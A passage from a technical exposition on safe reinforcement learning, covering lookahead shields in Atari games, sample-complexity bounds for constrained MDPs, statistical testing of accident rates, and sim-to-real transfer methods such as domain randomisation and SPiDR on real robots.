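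The critic uses several networks because networks trained on the same data tend to make different predictions about unfamiliar situations. If the standard deviation of their predictions exceeds a threshold, the planner ignores the prediction but does not prune the action, so an unfamiliar action stays available even if it is dangerous. In the experiments, a strict threshold of 0.1 made the planner ignore most of the critic's predictions, and the cost exceeded the limit. At 0.5, the cost stayed within the limit, with far fewer violations. Pruning uncertain actions as well would be safer, but in an unfamiliar place it might leave the agent with no actions.

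When the planning horizon in training was short, the critic learned the costs of a poor policy, and the agent then violated constraints during operation. A longer horizon let the agent work closer to the limit. The agent was safer when the training simulator overestimated the rover's sensor by at most 11.7 per cent than when the error reached 32.5 per cent.

A second task, Safe Gridworld, shows the advantage of using two simulators. In the top row of the grid, wind pushes the agent down one square with probability 0.3, sometimes into an unsafe square. The fast simulator had no wind, and the training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. C-MCTS kept to a route on the right and had no violations in 100 episodes. CC-MCP sometimes took the windy route because it relied on the fast simulator for its cost estimates. Parthasarathy and colleagues designed this task to expose the weakness of planning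 with a crude model, so it provides little evidence of how often the problem arises elsewhere.

### Shields that look ahead

Lookahead can also protect an agent that has already learned its task. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games, such as not letting a gun overheat. They tested agents trained by several leading algorithms, and all of them broke 24 of the rules. Their shield runs the game's emulator ahead for $H$ steps and picks the agent's highest-ranked action among those that begin a safe path.

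With 18 actions and $H = 5$, there are up to 1.9 million paths to check. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and looks for alternatives only if that plan breaks a rule. The emulator is the game itself, so there is no model error.

The shield guarantees that the agent will begin a safe path of $H$ steps whenever one exists. If none exists, the shield returns control to the original agent. This guarantee is limited because the agent can still enter a state where every path is unsafe, as happens with the car that brakes one step too late.

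Giacobbe and colleagues tested the five-step shield on two agents, a DQN and a newer type called IQN. In all 30 test runs, both shielded agents obeyed every rule that depends only on the last few frames. For example, the gun cools if the agent stops firing. But the DQN broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield. In the bowling game, a bad throw misses all the pins hundreds of frames after the ball is released, too far ahead for the shield to search.

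*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) looks further ahead by replacing the emulator with a faster model that the agent learns from experience. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps. A safety critic estimates the cost beyond that point, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. If at least 99 per cent of the futures are safe, the agent may take the action. Otherwise a backup policy, trained only to minimise cost, takes over.

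The 99 per cent requirement is stricter than the safety level it is meant to ensure. Goodall and Belardinelli accept a 0.1 probability of a violation within the horizon and set aside 0.09 for errors in the estimate. Their theorem for learned models says that the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of simulated futures is at least

$$\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

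and the model's error per step is small enough. With 512 futures and $\epsilon = 0.09$, $\delta$ is about 0.25, so the theorem allows one check in four to be wrong by more than the margin. Even without such errors, a risk of 0.1 in every 30 steps would add up to 0.65 over 300 steps.

The table shows how often each agent broke a rule during ten million steps of training, with one run per game. All three agents used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model.

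| Game | No protection | Lagrangian penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97 per cent in KungFuMaster but by only 21 per cent in Enduro, a driving game. Rainbow, an older algorithm without a shield, had fewer violations in Enduro than the shielded agent, at 108,000. Even in the best case, thousands of violations remained. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield offers few guarantees early in training, before the model, the critic and the backup policy have learned the game.

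Another weakness of this shield is that it simulates the agent continuing to follow its ordinary policy. It may therefore detect a likely crash without establishing that the backup policy can still prevent it. The RECREG algorithm by Goodall and Belardinelli instead tests what happens if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action, so it can intervene while a rescue is still possible. RECREG also handles rules that depend on earlier events by adding a record of those events to the state. In Seaquest, for instance, a submarine may surface only after it has picked up a diver.

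### Simulating before or during operation

An agent with a stored threat function reacts much faster than one that simulates at every decision. Three-step MPC needed almost three seconds for each move in Jam, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel more than four metres. Tree search can stop at any time, but stopping early leaves the planner with weaker evidence about danger. If an action causes an accident with probability 0.001, 390 simulations of it have only a 32 per cent chance of including one. Reconnaissance can run billions of simulated steps to assess the same danger before the robot starts work.

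Storing the results need not take much memory. The larger threat network of Maeda and colleagues has roughly half a million parameters, which take up about two megabytes. An agent that plans online can discard most of its search tree after each move, but it must carry the simulator and a processor fast enough to run it.

Online simulation adapts to change better than a threat function does. If a robot's brakes wear out, engineers can update one number in the simulator and the next decision will reflect it, whereas a threat function would need new reconnaissance.

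The RP theorem bounds the danger of a whole episode if the threats are exact and the baseline is safe enough. A lookahead shield with an exact simulator needs neither condition, but its guarantee covers only the steps up to its horizon. Engineers can test a fixed threat function on difficult cases before they release the robot, while an online planner computes new estimates in each situation.

C-MCTS and the shield with a learned model combine the two approaches by running a short search and then applying a stored estimate of danger to the state where it ends. The same could be done for the car 0.39 units from the wall. If the car holds its speed for one step and then brakes, the four-step search ends with it 0.05 units from the wall and moving at 0.04. It needs another 0.06 units to stop, so a threat function with a braking baseline would give this state a threat of 1, and the planner would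 reject holding speed. If the car brakes at once, the search ends with it 0.11 units from the wall and moving at 0.02, where the threat is zero.

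## How much simulation a safety guarantee requires

Whether an agent simulates before it starts work or before each decision, it acts on estimates, and too few rollouts can make a dangerous policy look safe. Consider first a single finished policy with an unknown accident probability $p$. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all end without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 0.05 when

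$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ rollouts without an accident, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the accident probability is below about $3/n$. Verifying a budget of 0.01 takes 300 accident-free rollouts, and verifying a budget of 0.0001 takes 30,000. On the 200-step circuit, 30,000 laps are six million steps, which take two minutes on a simulator that runs at 50,000 steps per second.

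A policy's true accident probability must be far below its budget for the policy to pass such a test reliably. With a budget of 0.01, a policy with a true accident probability of 0.005 has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 rollouts without an accident. At 0.001, the chance is 74 per cent. A longer test can allow for some accidents. One accident in 474 rollouts supports the same claim as none in 300, and so do two in 630. But the engineer must fix the number of rollouts in advance, because adding more until the result looks good raises the chance of passing an unsafe policy above 5 per cent.

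Retraining a policy after each failed test causes a similar problem. If an engineer tests 20 policies that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Requiring 600 clean rollouts per policy instead of 300 brings that chance back to about 5 per cent.

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a theorem from control engineering that includes the $3/n$ rule as its simplest case. The theorem also covers rollouts with accidents and safety models fitted to the same rollouts. Fitting weakens the evidence, so if the model has ten adjustable parameters and no rollout contains an accident, the limit is about $15.7/n$ instead of $3/n$.

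In Ant, one of their test tasks, a policy controls a simulated four-legged robot. From 1,000 rollouts, they estimated with 99.9 per cent confidence that its probability of breaking the safety rules was between 0.11 and 0.41. Further training that concentrated on doubtful situations narrowed the range to 0.09 to 0.18, while the same amount of ordinary training gave 0.20 to 0.45. The upper limits may be slightly too low, because they come from a simplified formula that can give a risk of zero after any set of rollouts without violations, however small. An upper limit of 0.18 is still 18 times a budget of 0.01.

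### Measuring danger near the threshold

The RP algorithm needs more than a test of one policy, since it compares the threat of every action with a threshold. If an action has a true threat of $p$, the estimate from $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Relative to $p$ itself, this is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a relative error of 10 per cent takes

$$n \approx \frac{100}{p}$$

rollouts. At a threshold of 0.001, that is 100,000 rollouts for each state and action. With only 10,000, the standard error is about 0.0003, almost a third of the threshold.

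Doubling the episode length quadruples the simulation required. The undiscounted threshold is $c/T$, so an action near it needs $100T/c$ rollouts of up to $T$ steps each, or $100T^2/c$ steps in all. For the 200-step circuit with a budget of 0.01, the total is 400 million steps for one action in one state, which takes more than two hours at 50,000 steps per second. Repeating this for 15 actions in each of the 100,000 starting states that Maeda and colleagues used would take about 380 years.

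A practical design would need fewer rollouts, because a neural network shares information between similar states, and sampling rare accidents on purpose can reduce the number further. Most actions also need far less precision. At a threshold of 0.001, 3,000 rollouts without a crash are enough to accept an action, and an action that causes a crash in half of its rollouts is clearly above the threshold after a few dozen. Only actions close to the threshold need 100,000. But once a network shares information between states, counting rollouts no longer gives a guarantee, because the error also depends on how well the network generalises.

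A guarantee must also hold for all the estimates at once. A margin of two standard errors on either side of an estimate contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time, so with 1.5 million state–action pairs, roughly 75,000 true values would lie outside their margins. To be 95 per cent sure that none does, the designer needs a margin of about 5.5 standard errors, and needs eight times as many rollouts to keep that margin as narrow as before. The number of rollouts per pair grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so ten times as many pairs would raise it by only another 15 per cent or so.

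### Bounds for the whole learning problem

How much simulation does it take to find a policy that is both safe and nearly optimal? Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer this for tasks with a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$. They count single simulated steps instead of whole rollouts. The task has no fixed end, reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and both have the same discount $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reward or cost is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. (Their constraint keeps a second reward above a limit, which is equivalent to keeping a cost below one.)

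Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state and action, the simulator supplies $N$ sampled next states. The observed frequencies become the transition probabilities of an empirical model.
2. The designer replaces the budget $c$ with a slightly different budget $c'$ to allow for errors in the model.
3. Starting with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0$, a standard planning method finds the policy that maximises $r - \lambda d$ in the model.
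4. The algorithm calculates the policy's expected cost in the model. As in CC-MCP, it raises the weight if this cost exceeds $c'$ and lowers it if there is room to spare, but here the weight also has an upper limit.
5. After many repetitions of steps 3 and 4, the output is a random mixture of all the policies found.

The proof also requires making a tiny random change to each reward, to break ties between actions, and rounding the weight to a grid. As in other Lagrangian methods, the first policy ignores cost, but here it is used only in the model. The algorithm uses the simulator only in the first step and evaluates every policy with the same samples.

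How many samples this takes depends on how strictly the final policy must meet the budget. Under *relaxed feasibility*, its reward may be up to $\epsilon$ below the best possible, and its cost may exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$. Under *strict feasibility*, the reward may still fall short by $\epsilon$, but the cost must be at most $c$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total numbers of samples are

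$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\epsilon^2}.$$

The *Slater constant* $\zeta$ is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest possible policy. If the budget is 10 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 7, then $\zeta = 3$.

The relaxed bound matches the best possible bound for a task with no constraint, so a constraint with some tolerance adds almost nothing to the amount of simulation needed. But a small budget needs a small tolerance. With a budget of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 1$, the relaxed guarantee would allow an expected cost of 1.01. Vaswani and colleagues note that the tolerances for reward and cost can differ. A cost tolerance of 0.001 would be more sensible here, but by the same formula it requires a million times as many samples as a tolerance of 1.

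These formulas are better for comparing tasks than for predicting computing time. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the relaxed formula gives $10^{10}$ samples, which would take a little over two days at 50,000 steps per second. The constants and logarithms in the proof multiply the number of samples by more than 100,000, raising the time to over 600 years. Researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in such proofs, and an actual run may need far fewer samples, but the guarantee would not cover a run that used fewer.

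### Why strict feasibility costs more

With $N$ samples for each state-action pair, the model's estimate of a policy's total reward or cost has an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)^3}$. For relaxed feasibility, this error only has to be about $\epsilon$, which gives the first formula.

For strict feasibility, the algorithm must plan with a budget $c' = c - \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is large enough to cover the error in the estimated cost. This tightening loses some reward. To see how much, take the best policy for the original budget and suppose the agent follows the safest policy instead in a fraction $q$ of its runs. The best policy costs at most $c$ and the safest costs $c - \zeta$, so the expected cost of this mixture is at most $c - q\zeta$. The expected reward falls by at most $q/(1-\gamma)$. A fraction $q = \Delta/\zeta$ is therefore enough to meet the tightened budget, and the loss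 is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\zeta}.$$

The tightening must be of order $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$ to keep the loss below $\epsilon$, and the cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Substituting this smaller error into the formula for relaxed feasibility gives the bound for strict feasibility.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\zeta = 1$, the tightening is on the order of 0.01. An error in the estimated cost that would hardly matter under relaxed feasibility can therefore rule out the best policy under strict feasibility.

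Vaswani and colleagues prove that every algorithm with a strict guarantee needs a number of samples of the same order in the worst case. They explain why with a choice between two actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one action earns 100 at a cost of $c + \zeta$, and the other earns nothing at a cost of $c - \zeta$. The best policy within the budget $c$ chooses each action with probability 0.5, which earns 50 on average and uses the whole budget.

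Suppose $\zeta = 1$ and the learner overestimates the cost of the safer action by 0.04. To keep its estimated cost within the budget, it has to choose that action with probability $1/(2 - 0.04) \approx 0.51$, so it loses about one point of reward. With $\zeta = 0.1$, the same error raises the probability to 0.625 and loses 12.5 points. If the learner underestimates the cost by 0.04, it chooses the safer action too rarely and exceeds the budget, by about 0.02 when $\zeta = 1$.

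The full proof uses a family of $SA + 1$ tasks that are identical except for one transition probability. An algorithm that cannot distinguish them will either break the constraint or lose too much reward in at least one, and distinguishing them takes many samples of every state and action.

Dividing the strict bound by the relaxed one gives

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, strict feasibility takes 10,000 times as many samples if $\zeta = 1$, 100 times as many if $\zeta = 10$, and the same number if $\zeta = 100$. But costs are never negative, so $\zeta$ cannot exceed the budget. It can reach 100 only if the budget is 100. That is the highest cost any policy can have, so every policy would satisfy the constraint.

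Budgets for serious accidents are much smaller. With $c = 0.01$, $\zeta$ is at most 0.01 and the ratio is at least $10^8$. The true requirement may be less severe, because the lower bound applies to the hardest tasks with a given $\zeta$. When accidents are rare, their number also varies little between episodes, which makes the average easier to estimate. With $c = 0$, the almost-sure constraint, there is no margin, so the strict bound is infinite. The $3/n$ rule gives a similar answer, because no finite number of clean rollouts can show that an accident is impossible.

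Designers rarely know $\zeta$ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show that about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. A reconnaissance phase that searches for the safest policy would also provide an estimate, because $\zeta$ is the budget minus that policy's expected cost.

### Unlucky samples and random mixtures

Even the strict guarantee holds only with high probability. The simulator's samples may happen to make a dangerous action look safe, and the final policy may then exceed the budget by any amount. The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is proportional to the permitted probability of failure, so cutting this probability from 5 per cent to one in a million multiplies the number of samples by less than five. The engineer cannot tell from the finished policy alone that the samples were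 misleading, but testing the policy with fresh rollouts may reveal it.

The random mixture is a more awkward limitation, because the guarantee covers only the average over its policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) defines such a mixture as drawing one policy at the start and following it forever. In the example with two actions, one policy always takes the higher-cost action and the other always takes the lower-cost one. The mixture's average cost equals the budget, but an agent that draws the first policy exceeds the budget by $\zeta$ for as long as it operates.

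Suppose a company has 100 delivery robots and a budget of 0.01 accidents per journey. Half of the policies in the mixture have an accident probability of 0.002 and the other half 0.018. If each robot keeps the first policy it draws, about 50 robots will run at almost twice the budget, although the fleet as a whole meets it. The fleet's owner may accept this, but someone living on a more dangerous robot's route probably won't. Drawing a new policy before every journey spreads the danger more evenly, though about half of the journeys still use a policy that exceeds the budget.

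This algorithm produces a mixture, but the problem does not require one. Vaswani and colleagues note that a single policy can always match the best performance if it may choose its actions at random in each state. An engineer can also draw a policy from the mixture, test it with rollouts and discard it if it fails, although the policies that pass will usually earn less reward. The RP algorithm avoids this problem when its threats are exact and its baseline is safe enough, because every policy that uses only the secure actions then stays within the budget.

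### Large tasks and tasks without an end

Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, which makes them useless for Jam and its $10^{36}$ states. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, replace the number of states and actions with a number of features $d$. Each state–action pair has a list of $d$ known numbers, and the reward, the cost and the transition probabilities must all be weighted sums of these numbers. An action's effects then follow from its features, so the simulator only needs to sample about $d$ well-chosen pairs. The bounds are

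$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\zeta^2\epsilon^2}.$$

With $d = 100$, $d^2$ is 10,000 whether the task has a thousand states or $10^{36}$. The bound for relaxed feasibility is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the known minimum for unconstrained tasks of this kind. Strict feasibility again requires $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$ times as much simulation as relaxed feasibility.

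These results follow from a general theorem that works with any planning method. Let $f$ be the larger of the planner's error and the error in the estimated cost. Under relaxed feasibility, the final reward is at most $4f$ below the best and the cost is at most $6f$ over the budget. Under strict feasibility, the loss of reward can reach $16f/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. With $f = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\zeta = 10$, the maximum loss of reward is 0.4 under relaxed feasibility and 16 under strict feasibility.

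The assumption about features is hard to meet because a designer would have to find features in advance that describe how a car skids or a pedestrian turns, and the effects of every action would have to be weighted sums of those features. These bounds do not apply to a neural network such as the one Maeda and colleagues trained, because it learns its own features.

For a machine that runs indefinitely, such as a sensor network with a limit on its average power, the long-run average may be more suitable than a discounted total. For this case, Wei and colleagues bound the number of simulator samples at $SA(B+L)/\epsilon^2$ for relaxed feasibility and $SA(B+L)/(\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$ for strict feasibility, subject to a condition on how much the rewards and costs vary. Here $B$ limits the expected time before the system settles into states that it keeps revisiting, and $L$ limits how much the starting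 state can affect the total reward or cost. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is now a margin in the average cost per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a margin of 1 in the discounted total corresponds to 0.01 per step, and the bounds for strict feasibility are then 10,000 times those for relaxed feasibility in both the discounted and average settings.

### The same number of samples without a simulator

Liu, Li and Yang (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that a simulator does not reduce the order of magnitude of the number of samples needed, even though it can start from any state. Their agent learns only from complete episodes of $T$ steps in the real environment. It needs about $SAT^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $SAT^5/(\zeta^2\epsilon^2)$ for strict feasibility. The strict result has the same order as the minimum for an algorithm with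 a simulator.

These episodes, however, are real. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, the relaxed formula gives $10^{10}$ episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If each episode had an accident probability of 0.01, learning would cause 100 million accidents on average.

Nor does the algorithm keep every episode within the budget. To encourage exploration, it deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has seldom tried, so it is drawn to the ones it knows least about. The paper limits only the total violation,

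$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_k (V_k - c)\right),$$

where $V_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$. One episode that exceeds the budget by 5 and five episodes that stay 1 below it add up to zero. This may be reasonable for an electricity bill, but a cautious drive on Tuesday does not undo a crash on Monday. "Strict feasibility" in this setting describes only the policy at the end of training.

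### Exchanging simulation, reward and risk

When simulator time is limited, designers can lower the remaining risk only by giving up reward. The table shows this for a single action and a threshold of 0.001. In each row, the designer accepts the action if its rollouts contain no more than the permitted number of accidents. That number is the largest for which an action with a threat of 0.001 or more has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted.

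| Rollouts | Accidents permitted | Threat at which an action passes nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.000035 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.00024 |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.00073 |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.00091 |

With 3,000 rollouts, the test reliably accepts only actions that are almost 30 times safer than they need to be, so the agent loses any reward it would have earned from safe actions that the test rejects. Most of the improvement comes from the first 100,000 rollouts. Increasing that number tenfold raises the last column by only a quarter.

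The designer could instead keep the 10,000 rollouts and accept every action with an *estimated* threat of 0.001 or less, which allows up to ten accidents. The agent would have more actions to choose from, but an action with a true threat of 0.0015 would have a 12 per cent chance of being accepted. In a task with thousands of such actions, hundreds would be accepted, and the agent would use the ones with the highest rewards.

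The same trade-off appears in the theory. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error in a policy's estimated cost is about $1000/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring constants. With a million samples per state and action and $\zeta = 10$, the designer can tighten the budget by 1 and lose up to 10 points of reward out of 100, or leave the budget alone and risk exceeding it by 1. A hundred times as many samples would reduce the tightening and the possible overrun to 0.1, and the possible reward loss to 1 point.

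Changing the task can be easier than either. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 0.008, so $\zeta = 0.002$. If better brakes reduce the safest policy's expected cost to 0.006, $\zeta$ doubles and the strict bound falls to a quarter of its previous value. A less crowded route or a lower top speed could have the same effect.

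## When the simulator differs from reality

More rollouts bring a policy's estimated accident probability closer to its true value in the simulator, but the probability in the real environment may differ. Even if a simulator is only slightly wrong at each step, the errors can add up over a long episode to far more than the budget allows.

### How small errors accumulate

The *total variation distance* measures the error in a single step. It is the largest difference between the probability of any set of next states in the simulator and its probability in the real environment. Suppose this distance is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action. By any given step, the simulated and real histories may already differ by some amount, and the next transition adds at most $\epsilon$. With this argument, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning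 for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove that the distance between whole episodes is at most the sum of the one-step distances. Over $T$ steps, therefore,

$$\left|P_{\text{real}}(\text{accident}) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{accident})\right| \le T\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the accident probability can be off by 0.2, which is 20 times a budget of 0.01.

The error can come close to this limit. Suppose a real car has a 0.001 chance per step of a burst tyre that causes a crash, and the simulator does not model burst tyres. A policy that never crashes in simulation then crashes in reality with probability $1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$ over 200 steps, and even thirty million crash-free laps in the simulator would not reveal this risk.

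To keep the difference below 0.01, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.00005. Even if the simulator omits only one hazard, and that hazard is equally likely everywhere, engineers would have to drive about 60,000 real steps, or 300 laps, without seeing it to be 95 per cent confident that $\epsilon$ is this small.

The RP algorithm needs an even more accurate simulator because it compares each threat with a threshold of $c/T$. A threat can be off by up to $T\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ must be below $c/T^2$ to keep the error smaller than the threshold. On the circuit, that limit is one step in four million.

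The limit $T\epsilon$ is a worst case that treats harmless errors the same as dangerous ones. It can also be useless for a simulator without randomness. If such a simulator always places the car a millimetre too far to the left, the simulated and real positions never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A better measure would account for how far apart the positions are.

### Domain randomisation

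Engineers seldom know the exact friction of a floor or strength of a motor. In domain randomisation, they train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with physical parameters drawn at random from a plausible range. A policy that copes with many levels of friction has a good chance of coping with the real one. According to As and colleagues, domain randomisation is the de facto tool for moving policies from simulators to real machines.

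In a constrained problem, domain randomisation limits the average cost over the versions:

$$E_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] \le c,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the parameters of a version and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost in it. The average can hide a dangerous version. Suppose a policy has an accident probability of 0.001 in the nine out of ten versions with a dry road and 0.05 in the tenth, where the road is icy. The average is 0.0059, which is within a budget of 0.01. But if the real road is icy, the car drives at five times its budget.

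The average can also be too low because every version has the same fault. In an example by As and colleagues, an agent makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. In every simulated version, a bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and a cautious action with probability 0.50. In reality, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. The budget allows a probability of at most 0.55, so the agent learns to take the bold action and exceeds the budget in reality. Giving some versions more weight than others would not help, because both probabilities are 0.05 too low in every version.

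Widening the range of parameters does not always solve the problem either. As and colleagues widened the throttle range of a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its budget in the test environment.

### A bound on the real cost

The SPiDR algorithm keeps domain randomisation but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulator seems unreliable. It starts from a bound on the real cost that uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones. A uniform position error of one millimetre therefore gives a distance of one millimetre.

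Let $D_\xi(s,a)$ be this distance for version $\xi$, and let $L$ be the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. With the same discount $\gamma$ for reward and cost, the bound is equivalent to

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le E_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi) + L\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k+1}E\left[D_\xi(s_k,a_k)\right]\right],$$

where $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the states and actions of a simulated episode. At each step, the simulator misplaces the agent by $D_\xi$ on average, which can hide at most $L D_\xi$ of future cost.

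Suppose $L$ is 0.5 for the car on the circuit and the simulator misplaces the car by 0.0001 units at every step, only a thousandth of the distance it covers in one step at top speed. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about 0.005, half of a budget of 0.01.

Simulator errors affect the bound only in states that the policy visits. An agent can therefore lower its bound by avoiding states that the simulator models badly, even if they look safe in simulation.

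### Disagreement as a penalty

The designers cannot calculate $L$ or $D_\xi$ without data from the real environment. SPiDR estimates the unreliability of the simulator from the disagreement among its versions. It passes the same state and action to an ensemble of $n$ versions, collects the sampled next states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and adds up the variances of their components:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),$$

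where $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state from version $i$, such as the car's speed. The training procedure is as follows:

1. Draw many versions of the simulator for rollouts, and draw an ensemble of $n$ more for each of them.
2. At each step of a rollout, let the policy choose an action and calculate the next state in the rollout's own version.
3. Calculate $v(s,a)$ from the ensemble and record the cost as $d(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight.
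4. Train the policy on these rollouts with any algorithm for constrained problems, and keep the original budget.

Only the ensemble and the penalty are new compared with ordinary domain randomisation. Suppose three versions predict that a braking car will slow to 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 units per step on a bend, but to 0.059, 0.060 or 0.061 on a straight. The predictions on the bend are 20 times further apart, so the variance there is 400 times larger. Braking on the bend therefore uses up some of the agent's cost budget even if no version predicts a crash, so the agent learns to slow down before the bend.

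### What the theorems cover

As and colleagues prove that a policy meets the budget in the real environment if it meets the penalised constraint in simulation. The proof uses a penalty based on the true distances, which the algorithm doesn't know:

$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\max_\xi D_\xi(s,a).$$

This is larger than necessary, since the bound above requires only $\gamma L D_\xi$ per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra factor is 100. The theorem still holds, but a designer who used this formula would get a far more cautious policy than safety requires.

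The theorem also assumes that $L$ is finite for every policy, that the distances are finite, and that some policy meets the penalised constraint. The assumption about $L$ excludes some ordinary crashes. If a car needs exactly 0.30 units to stop and nothing is random, it stops safely from 0.301 units away from a wall but crashes from 0.299. As the two starting distances get closer to 0.30, the change in cost per unit of distance grows without limit. Random variation in the brakes or the road would smooth out this jump in cost.

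A separate theorem deals with the disagreement $v$. With high probability,

$$\max_\xi D_\xi(s,a) \le K_1 v(s,a) + K_2 G + \sqrt{\frac{K_3}{n}} + \frac{K_4}{n},$$

where $K_1$ to $K_4$ do not depend on $n$ except through logarithms. $G$ is an upper limit on how far the real transition probabilities, and those of each version, may differ from the average over the versions. A larger ensemble shrinks the last two terms but leaves $K_2 G$ unchanged. The theorem assumes that the sampled next states always have some minimum spread, so a large enough $\lambda$ could cover the remaining terms as well. But the designer would have to know $G$ to choose it, and simulation alone cannot provide that number.

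$G$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real environment can produce a next state that no version can. The theorem therefore does not apply if ice causes a kind of skid that is missing from every version.

### Tests on real robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then evaluated each one in five real trials on the car or ten on the Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena, and collisions at higher speed incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow changing commands for speed and direction. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint exceeded 75 per cent of its limit, because excessive movement can make the legs collide.

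On both robots, policies trained with plain domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it. SPiDR also got more reward on the car, because the policies from plain randomisation were faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. Using a different learning algorithm gave similar safety results on the Go1.

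A simpler precaution is to lower the budget during training. With simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0, the car's real cost fell but remained too high. At a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower budget also applies the same caution everywhere, whereas the SPiDR penalty is small where the versions agree.

RAMU, an earlier algorithm designed to tolerate errors in the model, followed the Go1 commands in only 12 per cent of its trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. The comparison is not quite fair, because RAMU trained in a single version of the simulator. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better with domain randomisation. The difference may therefore be due more to randomisation than to the penalty.

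These trials are too few to show that a policy stays within a small budget. If a policy completes ten independent trials without a fall, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability of falling is below about 0.26. With five trials, the limit is 0.45.

The method for choosing $\lambda$ also uses the real robot. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. The first trial can be safe if the initial value is high enough, but later trials approach the limit by design. On the car, they tried values of $\lambda$ from 45 to 65, and 45 gave good performance within the budget. Someone with only a simulator would have to use a larger $\lambda$ and accept a lower reward.

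### Errors that every version shares

Disagreement among the simulated versions cannot reveal an error they all share. Suppose a real bridge has a strong crosswind, but no version of the simulator includes wind. All the versions predict that the car will drive straight across, so $v$ is close to zero. Increasing $\lambda$ does not help because $\lambda v$ may still be very small, and the car learns to cross the bridge at full speed.

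The penalty can also be large where there is no danger. If the versions use different friction values for a wide, empty field, the agent will avoid the field.

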